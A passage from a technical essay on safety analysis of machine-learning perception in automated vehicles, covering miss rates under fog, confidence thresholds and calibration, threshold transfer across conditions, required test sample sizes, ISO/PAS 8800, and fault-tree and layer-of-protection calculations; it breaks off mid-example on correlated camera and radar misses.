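The team could avoid this error by counting dangerous patterns in complete recorded approaches. It would then find them in 10% of approaches both by day and by night, which gives the correct total of 0.1. But it still would not know what to do about them, and without splitting the count by fog, it could not predict the risk of about 0.3 for a fleet that meets fog in 30% of its approaches.

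Even the foggy group may need dividing further. If the detector never detects 41% of cars in fog and finds all the others, 4.1% of all approaches contain the dangerous pattern, fewer than in the table. But the tracker no longer helps, so the risk with one is about 15 times as high as before. The entry in the cause column would be the same in both cases.

### Whether rates are enough without causes

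ISO 21448 asks engineers to identify triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always possible, and they argue that engineers can show that a vehicle is safe without doing so. A detector may miss an object because of its surroundings, noise, or a general look of the scene that nobody can put into words. To prove that one condition caused a miss, engineers might need a second image that differs from the first only in that condition. Such images are hard to make. For example, an image editor that removes fog from a scene may also alter the car in it.

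Czarnecki and Kuwajima judged in 2024 that methods for explaining neural networks' decisions did not yet help with safety assurance in practice. They propose measuring the miss rate for each group of conditions instead. The vehicle meets its target if those rates are low enough when weighted by how often each group occurs, even if nobody can explain the remaining misses.

This is correct as a statement about the total. Cars with raised boot lids can go unnoticed in the nominal group, but failures to detect them still count towards the rate as long as the test data contains such cars as often as the road does. The argument depends on that condition. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* objects that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs on real roads, so any measured failure rate remains an approximation. It accepts that assurance will need statistical arguments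 but holds that these must be supported by an understanding of how weaknesses in a model lead to failures. This matters more at lower target rates, because the estimate has to be more exact.

The first practical difficulty is choosing the groups. Ten conditions with three levels each, such as no fog, light fog and dense fog, produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the dangerous pattern occurs in fewer than one approach in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 approaches in which it never occurs. Testing every combination this way would take about 177 million approaches, so they have to decide which conditions to ignore or merge. A good reason for ignoring the colour of the road signs, for example, is that it probably does not affect car detection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept part of this point, since they recommend using lists of known triggering conditions to choose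 the groups.

Rates are also a poor guide to repairs and to conditions that the team has not tested. Take two explanations for the 41% miss rate in fog. One is that fog lowers the contrast of the car. The other is that drivers switch on their rear fog lamps, and the training data contained few cars with these lamps lit. Both explanations fit the measured rates exactly, but they lead to different expectations:

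| Change | If low contrast is the cause | If the lamps are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke on the road, lamps off | Many misses | Few misses |
| Clear night, lamps on | Few misses | Many misses |
| Retraining on foggy images with lamps off | Fewer misses in fog | Little improvement |

If the fog lamps are the cause, a rule against driving in fog would not protect the vehicle when other drivers forget to switch theirs off afterwards. The engineers can test whether the lamps are the cause by parking a car on a test track in clear weather and driving towards it, first with the parked car's lamps on and then with them off. A large difference in the miss rate would be enough evidence, so they do not have to trace any calculation through the network or explain individual frames.

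This kind of experiment narrows the dispute considerably. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's strongest arguments concern explaining individual misses, and they describe statistical influences as more practical to establish, for example by adding weather to recorded data. They also concede that knowing the causes can help engineers fix a weakness and can strengthen a safety case. Causes are most needed for groups of misses, where the team has to decide what to repair and where else the same weakness might appear. A team whose fleet stays on the roads where it was tested, with the same detector and the same traffic, could do without knowing the causes for longer than one about to expand into another country.

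### Searching for groups with many errors

A team that does not know which groups to choose can search its test data for errors that the known conditions do not explain. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, tried this with a laser-based detector and recordings made mostly on European motorways.

Two experts first listed the conditions they thought would make the detector miss objects. An object might be partly outside the sensor's view, hidden behind something else, or affected by reflections, which depend on the weather. Adee and colleagues arranged these conditions in a Bayesian network and used 80% of the data to learn how often the detector missed objects under each combination. In the remaining 20%, they looked for results that were rare given the conditions, such as a missed car in full view.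 They flagged a scene if it contained more of these rare results than a 5% significance level allows.

The search flagged about 3.7% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to look at. For missed objects, the experts examined the 62 scenes from the run that flagged the most, and they could name a possible new condition in 33. Adee and colleagues then added three of the suggested conditions to the network, one at a time, and checked whether it flagged fewer scenes.

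| Suggested condition | Scenes in which experts named it | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Traffic density | 20 | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Motorway or town | 7 | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Parked, stopped or moving vehicle | 11 | +29.0% | Rejected |

The result for motorways and towns was inconclusive mainly because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from towns. The experts also noticed cars loaded on a trailer in five scenes, a condition that few people would have listed in advance. Adee and colleagues could not test it because nobody had labelled the trailers. In eight scenes, the experts blamed mistakes in the labels, so some of those misses may not have been the detector's errors.

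Identifying traffic density was useful because the experts had left it out of their original list, and a partition based on that list would have ignored it. But the test shows only that the network fits the data better with traffic density included. Adee and colleagues point out that some third factor might be responsible for the effect. Only one of the three plausible suggestions they tested held up, which is a reason to be careful with causes that experts write into a worksheet without testing them.

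Searches of this kind can also find groups whose high miss rates are due to chance. Suppose a detector misses 5% of frames everywhere, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 50 frames each. About three of the groups will contain eight or more misses, a rate of at least 16%. An engineer who looks at one of these groups will probably notice something the frames have in common. Before entering that feature as a cause, the team should collect new frames that share it and check whether the miss rate is still high.

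In the other 29 scenes, the experts found no new condition. Adee and colleagues class these as acceptable random occurrences, but add that the scenes may contain a condition the experts could not recognise. A team that uses rates can leave such scenes in the nominal group, where their misses still count towards the total, but it cannot give the vehicle a way to predict the next miss.

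## Rejecting uncertain outputs as a safeguard

Engineers can make a vehicle's software reject more of the detector's doubtful reports by raising the confidence threshold, even if the vehicle cannot predict the detector's next error. If a shadow on an empty lane scores 0.55, the vehicle brakes for it when the threshold is 0.50 and ignores it when the threshold is 0.70. A HAZOP team could therefore list the higher threshold as a safeguard in the row "car reported in an empty lane".

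The higher threshold also rejects any real car that scores between 0.50 and 0.70, so the vehicle does not brake for it. The safeguard against one deviation is therefore a cause of another, "stopped car not detected".

### What a threshold removes

Researchers first studied rejection in classifiers that can decline to answer. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised the trade-off between errors and unanswered inputs in 2010. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv let an image classifier give answers for only 60% of its test images. For 2% of the images it answered, the correct label was not among its five best guesses.

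Evaluations of rejection usually report two numbers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which applies rejection to decisions by language models, calls them coverage (the share of inputs that the model answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers). Neither number directly shows how many correct answers the model withheld.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports enough counts to calculate this for a classifier that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Its answers are ranked by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes. In the table, retention is the share of correct answers kept after rejection.

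| Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted | Correct answers withheld | Retention |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% | 0 | 100% |
| 9,397 | 418 | 4.4% | 313 | 97% |
| 8,482 | 174 | 2.1% | 984 | 89% |
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.2% | 4,300 | 54% |

The number of correct answers rejected for each error removed rises quickly. The first 603 rejections remove 290 wrong answers and 313 correct ones, or about one correct answer per error. The ratio is almost three between the second and third rows, and 20 between the third and fourth.

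Suppose rejection worked as well on the braking detector as in the third row. About 20 of its 80 false reports would remain. It would also lose about 200 of its 1,900 correct reports, which would raise its miss rate from 5% to 15%. If the misses were independent, the probability of 19 or more misses in a 150-frame approach would rise from 0.0002 to about 0.8. A tracker could bridge most of those gaps. But an unusual car may score low in every frame, and the threshold would then reject every report of it for the whole approach.

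When a classifier declines to answer, the gap is visible and a person can look at the image instead, but rejecting an object detector's bounding box leaves no visible gap. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a different kind of rejection for a stop-sign detector. Software checks each image before the detector runs and rejects it if it is too dark or too noisy, or if the camera is damaged. The rejection can trigger a safe state, such as slowing down. This check cannot catch the detector's errors on good images.

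### Choosing a price for a missed car

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the team would accept to avoid one miss. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, call this number λ and derive the threshold from it. If a report has probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average. Rejecting it costs p misses, which are worth λp false alarms. The software should keep the report when

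1 − p ≤ λp, so p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a report must be at least 50% likely to be real to be kept. The threshold falls to 9.1% with λ = 10 and to about 1% with λ = 100.

A team that worries mainly about missed cars would therefore accept many doubtful reports, while one that must keep wrong reports below 1% of those accepted would reject nearly all of them. Both aims are reasonable, since a vehicle that brakes for nothing can be hit from behind, but one threshold cannot serve both well. The rule also works only if p is a calibrated probability, and a detector's raw score may not be one.

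### High scores for wrong reports

Rejection works only if wrong reports tend to have lower scores than correct ones. For example, a detector might mistake a life-size photograph of a car on a trailer's rear doors for a real car. If the report has a score of 0.95, a threshold of 0.70 lets it through, and raising the threshold to 0.96 would reject most real cars as well. Models make more errors on rare inputs, so the safeguard is needed most there, but it is also weakest there because models tend to be overconfident about such inputs.

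*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors used outside their training conditions, explains that calibration often fails, so wrong detections can receive high scores, and correct ones can receive low scores and be discarded. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that as the test data moved further from the training data, the classifiers fell further behind the best possible choice of which inputs to reject and became "over-confidently wrong".

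Recalibrating the scores did not close this gap. In the paper, temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor, brought the scores closer to the observed share of correct answers but did not improve rejection. How well a threshold separates correct outputs from wrong ones depends on the order of the scores, which this rescaling largely preserves. If the photograph on the trailer scores higher than a real car in the rain, it will probably still do so afterwards.

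Some object detectors stay well calibrated in conditions they were not trained on. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images only and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset. They measured the average gap between the confidence scores and the share of correct detections. The gap stayed below 0.03 in all conditions for the three YOLO models, but it grew from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN, and from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night for DETR.

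Good calibration did not prevent the YOLO models from losing performance. Mahin and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false reports and badly placed boxes. YOLO11m's score fell by 24% in rain and 54% at night, but by only 6% and 22% for cars alone. Fog caused no overall loss. The two datasets may also differ in roads and cameras, so weather may not explain all of the change.

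A fixed threshold can be unsafe even with perfect calibration. When cars are harder to see, a calibrated detector should give many of them lower scores, so the threshold rejects more of them. Taylor and colleagues measured this effect for a camera detector that was allowed to miss 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a threshold chosen on clear-day images, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

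Separate thresholds helped less when Taylor and colleagues fixed the penalty for a miss instead of the miss rate. The combined penalty for misses and false alarms differed by at most 3% from that of a single threshold. The detector produced no matching box for 11% to 18% of objects, even with a minimum score of 0.001, so no threshold can recover them.

### A threshold used in another condition

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, asked whether a threshold that meets a limit in one condition still meets it in another. They studied detectors that find cars in laser scanner data, using two public collections of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes. For each collection they trained an ensemble of four networks with the same design but different random starting points. The ensemble reports a car only if at least three networks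 predict a box in roughly the same place.

They measured the uncertainty of each report in two ways:

spatial uncertainty = 1 − average overlap between the networks' boxes

existence uncertainty = 1 − average confidence of the four networks

A network that finds no box counts as having zero confidence. If the four confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the existence uncertainty is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4. The software rejects reports with uncertainty above the threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter in this study.

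The target limits the share of accepted reports that are wrong. Patel and Jung calculate this share for each frame and average it over all frames that contain a report in the condition. A report counts as wrong if its box does not sufficiently overlap a car that people marked in the data. This can overstate the errors, because some boxes may contain real cars that nobody marked.

A frame in which the software accepts nothing counts as zero. A threshold that rejects every report would therefore meet any limit, but the planner would treat the road as empty, so Patel and Jung also give the retention for every threshold that passes.

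The engineers chose the threshold with the statistical method Learn then Test. It starts with the strictest candidate and calculates how likely such good results would be if the true share of wrong reports exceeded the limit. If that probability is at most 5%, the candidate passes and the method moves to the next, looser one. It stops at the first failure and selects the last candidate that passed. The fixed order prevents the engineers from trying a hundred thresholds and keeping one that passed by luck.

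If the data are independent, the selected threshold has at least a 95% probability of meeting the limit, but only in the condition where the engineers selected it. Patel and Jung then applied thresholds unchanged in a second condition, switching in both directions between near and far cars, clear weather and rain, and the two collections. Each collection had its own detector, so switching collections changed the sensor, the location and the trained networks at once.

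For each transfer, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong reports in the second condition. The intervals below are invented and assume a limit of 1%.

| Confidence interval | Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% to 0.8% | Applicable | The data show that the threshold meets the limit |
| 1.4% to 2.6% | Not applicable | The data show that it exceeds the limit |
| 0.6% to 1.7% | Not determined | The data show neither |

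If even the strictest candidate fails in the first condition, there is no threshold to transfer.

### Results by frame and by recording

Patel and Jung fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before they computed any outcome, and added limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. No threshold passed the selection at 0.1% or 0.01%. The other three limits gave 240 outcomes across eight transfers, two measures of uncertainty and five random divisions of the data.

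They first treated every frame as independent evidence. Under this assumption, the test gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 cases. The table shows where thresholds exceeded the limit. Results in the 10% column hold for at least one of the two uncertainty measures.

| Selected on → used on | Limit of 1% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Near → far | Exceeded in 1 of 5 divisions, on KITTI | Exceeded in at least 4 of 5 |
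| Far → near | Exceeded in 3 of 5 divisions, on nuScenes | Met in all 5 |
| Clear → rain | Never shown to be exceeded | Exceeded in at least 4 of 5 |
| Rain → clear | Never shown to be exceeded | Met in all 5 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | Exceeded in all 5 | Exceeded in all 5 |

Thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct reports. One threshold moved from KITTI to nuScenes met the limit by rejecting almost every report. These losses came mainly from the limit itself rather than the transfer, since thresholds that Patel and Jung selected and used in the same condition still had a median retention of at most 33%.

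Retention also leaves out the cars that the ensemble never reported, so a team needs to know what share of the marked cars the ensemble finds as well. On nuScenes, the ensemble found only 40% of them before the software applied any threshold. If a threshold kept 29% of those, about 12% of the marked cars would reach the planner. The networks had completed only about half of their planned training on nuScenes, so a commercial detector would probably do better.

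The per-frame results have a more basic weakness, because the frames are not independent. A nuScenes recording lasts about 20 seconds and has a labelled frame every half second. If the vehicle waits behind one easily recognised car, the recording can contain about 40 correct frames that are nearly the same observation. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis with each recording as a single unit.

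Only 5 of the 240 outcomes were then decided. All five came from nuScenes and showed that a threshold met the 10% limit. The recordings did not show that any threshold met the 1% limit after a transfer, or that any threshold exceeded a limit.

When Patel and Jung kept each recording in one part of the data but still counted frames, the transfers that had consistently failed before consistently failed again. The results therefore changed mostly because there are fewer recordings than frames to count. The failures in rain and at far distance may be real, but there are too few recordings to establish them at the stated error probability.

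### Why a common measure missed the change in rain

Engineers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong report has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

With a threshold selected in clear weather at the 10% limit, the average share of wrong reports per frame rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. The AUROC for existence uncertainty does not show this increase, as it was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain.

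The reason is that AUROC compares wrong reports with correct ones without counting how many there are of each. In clear weather 33% of all reports were wrong, and in rain 42%. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct reports and 22% of wrong ones in both kinds of weather:

| Out of 100 reports | Clear | Rain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct reports | 67 | 58 |
| Wrong reports | 33 | 42 |
| Correct reports accepted | 53.6 | 46.4 |
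| Wrong reports accepted | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Wrong share of accepted reports | 12% | 17% |

The two acceptance rates are invented, but the last row matches the overall shares that Patel and Jung measured. The threshold filters equally well in both conditions, but there are more wrong reports in rain.

The average share of wrong reports per frame rose more than the overall share because the wrong reports were also spread differently across frames. One wrong report makes a frame 10% wrong if it is among ten accepted reports, but 100% wrong if it is the only one. The study does not show that rain caused the change, because there were only 24 rain scenes and they also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic.

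The transfer from nuScenes to KITTI is a more extreme case. The AUROC of spatial uncertainty rose from 0.749 to 0.905, yet the threshold failed. The KITTI networks agreed more closely with one another, and the median uncertainty of a correct report was 0.12, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes, so a threshold that was strict on nuScenes was loose on KITTI. At the 10% limit, it accepted about 25% of the wrong reports on KITTI and 8% of those on nuScenes.

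AUROC did fall at far distance, where correct and wrong reports became harder to tell apart. On KITTI it dropped from 0.915 for near cars to 0.845 for far ones. AUROC can therefore help detect this kind of change, but a team has to test a threshold directly to know whether it meets a limit.

### How many recordings a limit requires

The minimum amount of data follows from a short calculation. Suppose each unit, such as a recording, either contains an error or does not, and the true error rate is just above the limit α. A single unit is then free of errors with a probability of about 1 − α. If the units are independent, the probability that all n of them are free of errors is about

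(1 − α)ⁿ

An error-free test is convincing only if this probability is small, at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − α) ≤ ln(δ)

Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A limit of 1% then requires 299 units without an error, and a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, n is about 3/α. Patel and Jung allow an error probability of 5% when selecting a threshold and 2.5% when testing it on separate data, so the test needs slightly more units.

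| Limit | Error-free units to select | Error-free units to test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

The nuScenes data provided 68 recordings for selection and 67 for testing, and in each part only 9 to 12 of them were in rain. Even 12 rain recordings without an error could support a limit no lower than

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

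These are minimum numbers for perfect results. With one error, a standard binomial test of the 1% limit needs 473 units instead of 299.

Selecting and testing a threshold for rain at the 1% limit takes at least 667 scenes, which at 20 seconds each is less than four hours of driving. Finding enough separate occasions with rain is harder than recording for that long. An engineer cannot drive through one storm for four hours and cut the recording into 667 scenes. Patel and Jung point out that scenes from one continuous drive share the same vehicle, day and weather, so even whole scenes may be less independent than they look.

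This calculation can use distance instead of recordings. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in ISO 21448 for automatic emergency braking. Unintended braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Dividing the total distance people drive in a year by the number of such collisions gives B, the average distance between them.

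The example treats unintended braking as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If the true rate is one per distance B, the probability of driving a distance τ without an event is exp(−τ/B). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the vehicle must drive at least −ln(0.05) × B, or about three times B, without an event. If B is one million kilometres, that is about three million kilometres without unintended braking. Extra distance from driving repeatedly past the same bridge would provide little independent evidence.

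### Entering the threshold on the worksheet

A worksheet that lists the rejection threshold as a safeguard should also list it as a cause. The example below uses the earlier estimate for the braking detector.

| Deviation | Column for the threshold | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Car reported in an empty lane | Safeguards | Removes about 60 of 80 false reports |
| Stopped car not detected | Causes | Withholds about 200 of 1,900 correct reports; miss rate rises from 5% to 15% |

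Both entries should state the conditions in which engineers tested the threshold and the number of independent recordings they used. If nobody has shown that the threshold works in rain, the team should assess false reports in rain as though it removed none of them. In the second row, the team should still allow for the threshold withholding reports of real cars, because it can do this even if it fails to stop false reports.

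Patel and Jung likewise call for a second target, a minimum share of marked cars that reach the planner. A team should use a transferred threshold only if it meets both targets. If the data show that the threshold exceeds its limit in the new condition, the supplier can choose another for that condition or a common one that passes in several conditions. The vehicle manufacturer can also restrict where the vehicle drives itself or add a measure elsewhere in the system. If the data are inconclusive, the team should treat the condition as unverified and collect more recordings.

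A separate threshold for rain requires a rain sensor, whose mistakes then count toward the safeguard's error rate. A common threshold avoids this. For near and far cars, Patel and Jung found no case in which a common threshold exceeded its limit, but it kept fewer near cars than a threshold chosen for near cars alone.

A safety case that relies on several test results must also divide the permitted error probability among them. Splitting a total of 5% equally among ten conditions gives each 0.5%, which raises the minimum for a 1% limit from 299 to 528 error-free units per condition. Most of the extra work comes from recording ten conditions instead of one, because the number of units per condition less than doubles.

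### When a requirement holds for only some inputs

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends the automotive standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, including those that serve as safety mechanisms. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so it does not replace the HAZOP worksheet, but it governs what the detector's developers must tell the people who fill in that worksheet.

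According to Hawkins, developers must identify and report to those engineers whether the AI system fails to fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only a limited part of the input space, the range of inputs for which it is meant to work. They must also list the system's known weaknesses and where in the input space they occur. The engineers can then add protection elsewhere. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that the engineers may also have to adjust the requirements if the AI system cannot meet them.

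Hawkins illustrates the process with a detector that must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Separate requirements limit false detections and errors in position. For testing, Hawkins combines all three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen model met this requirement up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale used. If the permitted driving conditions include thicker haze, the developers have to report that part of the input space.

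Average precision can hide the trade-off between false detections and missed ones at a given rejection threshold. Taylor and colleagues object that it summarises performance over many thresholds and does not give the miss rate at the one in use. A stop-sign detector could pass with an average precision of 0.90 and then miss more than 5% of signs because someone raised its threshold to suppress false detections. The developers therefore need to recheck the original requirements at the final threshold.

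ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply the limit itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises it for assuming that somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, and argues that nobody has done so for a vehicle that drives itself in traffic jams. Patel and Jung do not derive their 1% limit from a risk target either. More guidance may follow. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) lists a technical report begun in June 2026, and in October ISO registered a new series of full standards under the number 8800, including *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), which will set general requirements.

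Developers must report any requirement that a system is known not to meet, or to meet only for some inputs. With 12 rain recordings, they may not know whether the detector meets its limit in rain. They should report this too, so that the HAZOP team can decide whether to keep the vehicle from driving itself in rain until there are enough recordings.

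## Combining error rates across components and safeguards

A HAZOP row lists the safeguards against a deviation, but not how often each one fails. Engineers in the process industries often add those numbers afterwards with layers of protection analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety published the standard guide to it, *Layer of Protection Analysis*, in 2001. The team takes one cause and one consequence from the worksheet and calculates

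accident frequency = frequency of the cause × P₁ × P₂ × …

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it. If the result is higher than the company tolerates, the team adds a safeguard or makes an existing one more reliable.

### One line for the cooling water

In this example, the cause is the broken linkage on the cooling line. The figures below are invented but typical in size for such an analysis.

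| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linkage breaks and the valve stays closed | 0.1 per year | 0.1 per year |
| Operator does not open the bypass in time | 0.1 | 0.01 per year |
| Emergency shutdown fails | 0.01 | 0.0001 per year |

The predicted rate is one runaway reaction in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only one in 100,000 years, it needs a further tenfold reduction, which an automatic bypass with a failure probability of 0.1 would provide.

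The multiplication is valid only if each safeguard fails independently of the cause and of the other safeguards. The reactor had two alarms, but both needed the same operator to respond, so the team can count them as only one safeguard. Since the operator in the real incident did not open the bypass, a cautious analyst would give the operator no credit, which raises the estimate to one runaway in 1,000 years. The automatic bypass also needs its own flow sensor, because if it relied on the signal that showed the valve as "fully open", it would stay shut during this failure.

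A similar line for the braking vehicle would multiply the number of stopped cars it meets per hour by the probability that the camera's detector misses the car and the probability that a radar misses it too. The team needs a failure probability for the learned detector and a reason to believe that the radar fails independently of it.

### From the worksheet to a requirement on the classifier

Dong and colleagues connect HAZOP to numbers through a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to one unwanted event. Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a route, inspects equipment such as pipelines and docks by itself. They proceed in five steps:

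1. List what the mission requires, such as avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance from the equipment.
2. Run a HAZOP on departures from these requirements. In one row, misclassification sends a wrong value from the object detector to the path planner, and the vehicle may hit the equipment.
3. Write out the chain of events from each cause to its consequence.
4. Join the chains into a fault tree, with the consequence at the top and component failures at the bottom.
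5. Choose a tolerable probability for the top event, and try out values for the components until the tree meets it.

The third step is necessary because one deviation can have several causes and consequences, so a worksheet does not translate directly into a tree. The team may also have to repeat the HAZOP, since a mitigation can introduce new requirements.

An invented case shows how the last step works. Suppose the owner tolerates one loss of safe distance in 10,000 missions. The vehicle loses its distance if a thruster fails, or if the classifier misidentifies a piece of equipment and the acoustic guidance fails as well. When probabilities are small, the tree adds alternatives and multiplies independent failures that must happen together:

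P(loss) ≈ P(thruster) + P(misclassification) × P(acoustic failure)

If thruster failures take up 0.00004 of the permitted 0.0001, and the acoustic guidance fails one time in 100, misclassification can happen in at most 0.6% of missions. With 20 pieces of equipment per mission, that is about 0.03% per piece. The minimum reliability X on Qi and colleagues' worksheet would then be 99.97%.

Dong and colleagues do not calculate a figure for their own vehicle because they have no number for the top of the tree. They suggest using the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but warn that historical data may be lacking and urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting it.

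### Estimating how often the classifier is wrong

At the bottom of the tree, the team needs the probability of misclassification per random input, which depends on the operational profile. In their safety argument, Dong and colleagues define an input as the frame in which an object first comes into view, because later frames of the same object would not be independent trials. They count only mistakes that matter for safety.

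This definition leaves out whether the detector locates the object correctly, detects it in time and keeps track of it, which Dong and colleagues leave to future work. For the braking vehicle, a requirement based on it would cover the first detection of the stopped car but not a run of 19 missed frames later in the approach.

Their reliability model divides the possible inputs into small cells and calculates

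λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where λ is the overall probability of misclassification, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell on which the classifier is wrong. The engineers carry out four steps:

1. Make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from operating data how probable each cell is.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the classifier's errors.
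4. Add up the results, along with their uncertainty.

The formula resembles the one for fog and clear weather, but these cells are far smaller. Each cell contains an image and slightly altered versions of it, so the third step measures local robustness, which is whether small changes to an input change the answer.

Dong and colleagues first tried the model on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The model gave a misclassification probability of 0.49%, but would have given 0.30% if all cells had been equally probable. The first figure is higher because the classifier makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

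But the same classifier was wrong on 1.8% of the test points. If those points follow the operational profile, their error rate is also an estimate of the same probability, and it is more than three times as high. A likely reason is that Dong and colleagues take the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label in cells that contain no data. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the model records no errors there. Cars with raised boot lids could fall into these cells. Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong where a classifier does very badly across a whole region, and suggest paying people to label more inputs.

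The reported upper bound also looks too low. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. With the stated variance of 0.000004, the bound should be about 0.9%, but the paper reports 0.49%, barely above the estimate. Either the bound is wrong or the figures given as variances are not variances.

The input space for images has too many cells to check them all. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test a random selection of small regions around recorded images.

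Adversarial training uses images deliberately altered to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs, it raised the error rate on ordinary test images from 8.5% under ordinary training to 16.3%, but lowered the estimated misclassification probability from 32% to 10%. The two measures therefore favour different classifiers, and which one is safer depends on how often the system receives images like the altered ones. The probability estimates assume that inputs are spread evenly within each small region, which may not be true of changes in light or weather.

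Results for the vehicles were also mixed. Adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification probability for the underwater vehicle, but Dong and colleagues found that it could harm reliability for a real ground robot that recognizes five traffic signs. The table shows the detectors' average precision on test images, where 1 is perfect.

| Detector and object | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
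|---|---:|---:|
| Underwater vehicle, mean of six objects | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Docking cage only | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Ground robot, mean of five signs | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| One-way sign only | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The mean for the underwater vehicle fell only slightly, but a large part of the drop came from the docking cage, which the vehicle must recognise to dock. A fault tree needs a separate entry for such an object, because a single entry for "misclassification" would average its error rate with those of the other objects.

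Dong and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their other assumptions. The data may not represent actual use, since developers often collect similar numbers of examples of each class. They treat the estimates for different cells as independent, which they call "hard to justify in practice". For images, they count only the uncertainty from testing a sample of regions, not the uncertainty in the operational profile or in the robustness of each region. These simplifications are easier to accept when comparing two versions of a classifier than when showing that one stays below 0.03%.

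### The Bayesian network in HILLS

A fault tree is harder to evaluate when two branches share a cause or a safeguard. Suppose two kinds of labelling mistake can each spoil the training data, and a check misses each kind 10% of the time. If each kind has its own independent check, both get through 1% of the time. If a single check covers both kinds and misses either both or neither, both get through 10% of the time.

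Qi and colleagues use a Bayesian network to represent such links between the three levels of their HILLS method. The nodes stand for threats, causes and mitigations. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of the nodes pointing to it. In their example, one threat has a cause in the model's life cycle and another inside the model, and one mitigation serves two causes. Evidence about that mitigation can therefore change the estimates for both causes.

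Experts would have to replace the illustrative probabilities with real ones, and Qi and colleagues find it hard to turn abstract concepts at the higher levels into variables. They suggest assigning a probability of 100% to any threat with no arrows leading to it. The network then describes what happens if an attack occurs, but not how often attacks occur. They call using the network in practice an open challenge.

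The direction of the arrows is also questionable. They run from a threat to its causes, whereas *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends drawing them from cause to effect. In the HILLS layout, once a team knows that the threat has occurred, finding one cause doesn't change the probability of the other. In most investigations, though, finding a sufficient cause makes the alternatives less likely.

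### When two safeguards miss the same car

Say that the vehicle brakes if either its camera or its radar detects the stopped car. The camera misses the car in 0.1% of approaches and the radar in 1%. If they fail independently, both miss it in

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%

of approaches, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that all the camera's misses happen in fog, which affects 1% of approaches, and that the radar misses half of the cars in fog.

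| | Fog | Clear | All approaches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of approaches | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Camera misses the car | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Radar misses the car | 50% | about 0.5% | 1% |
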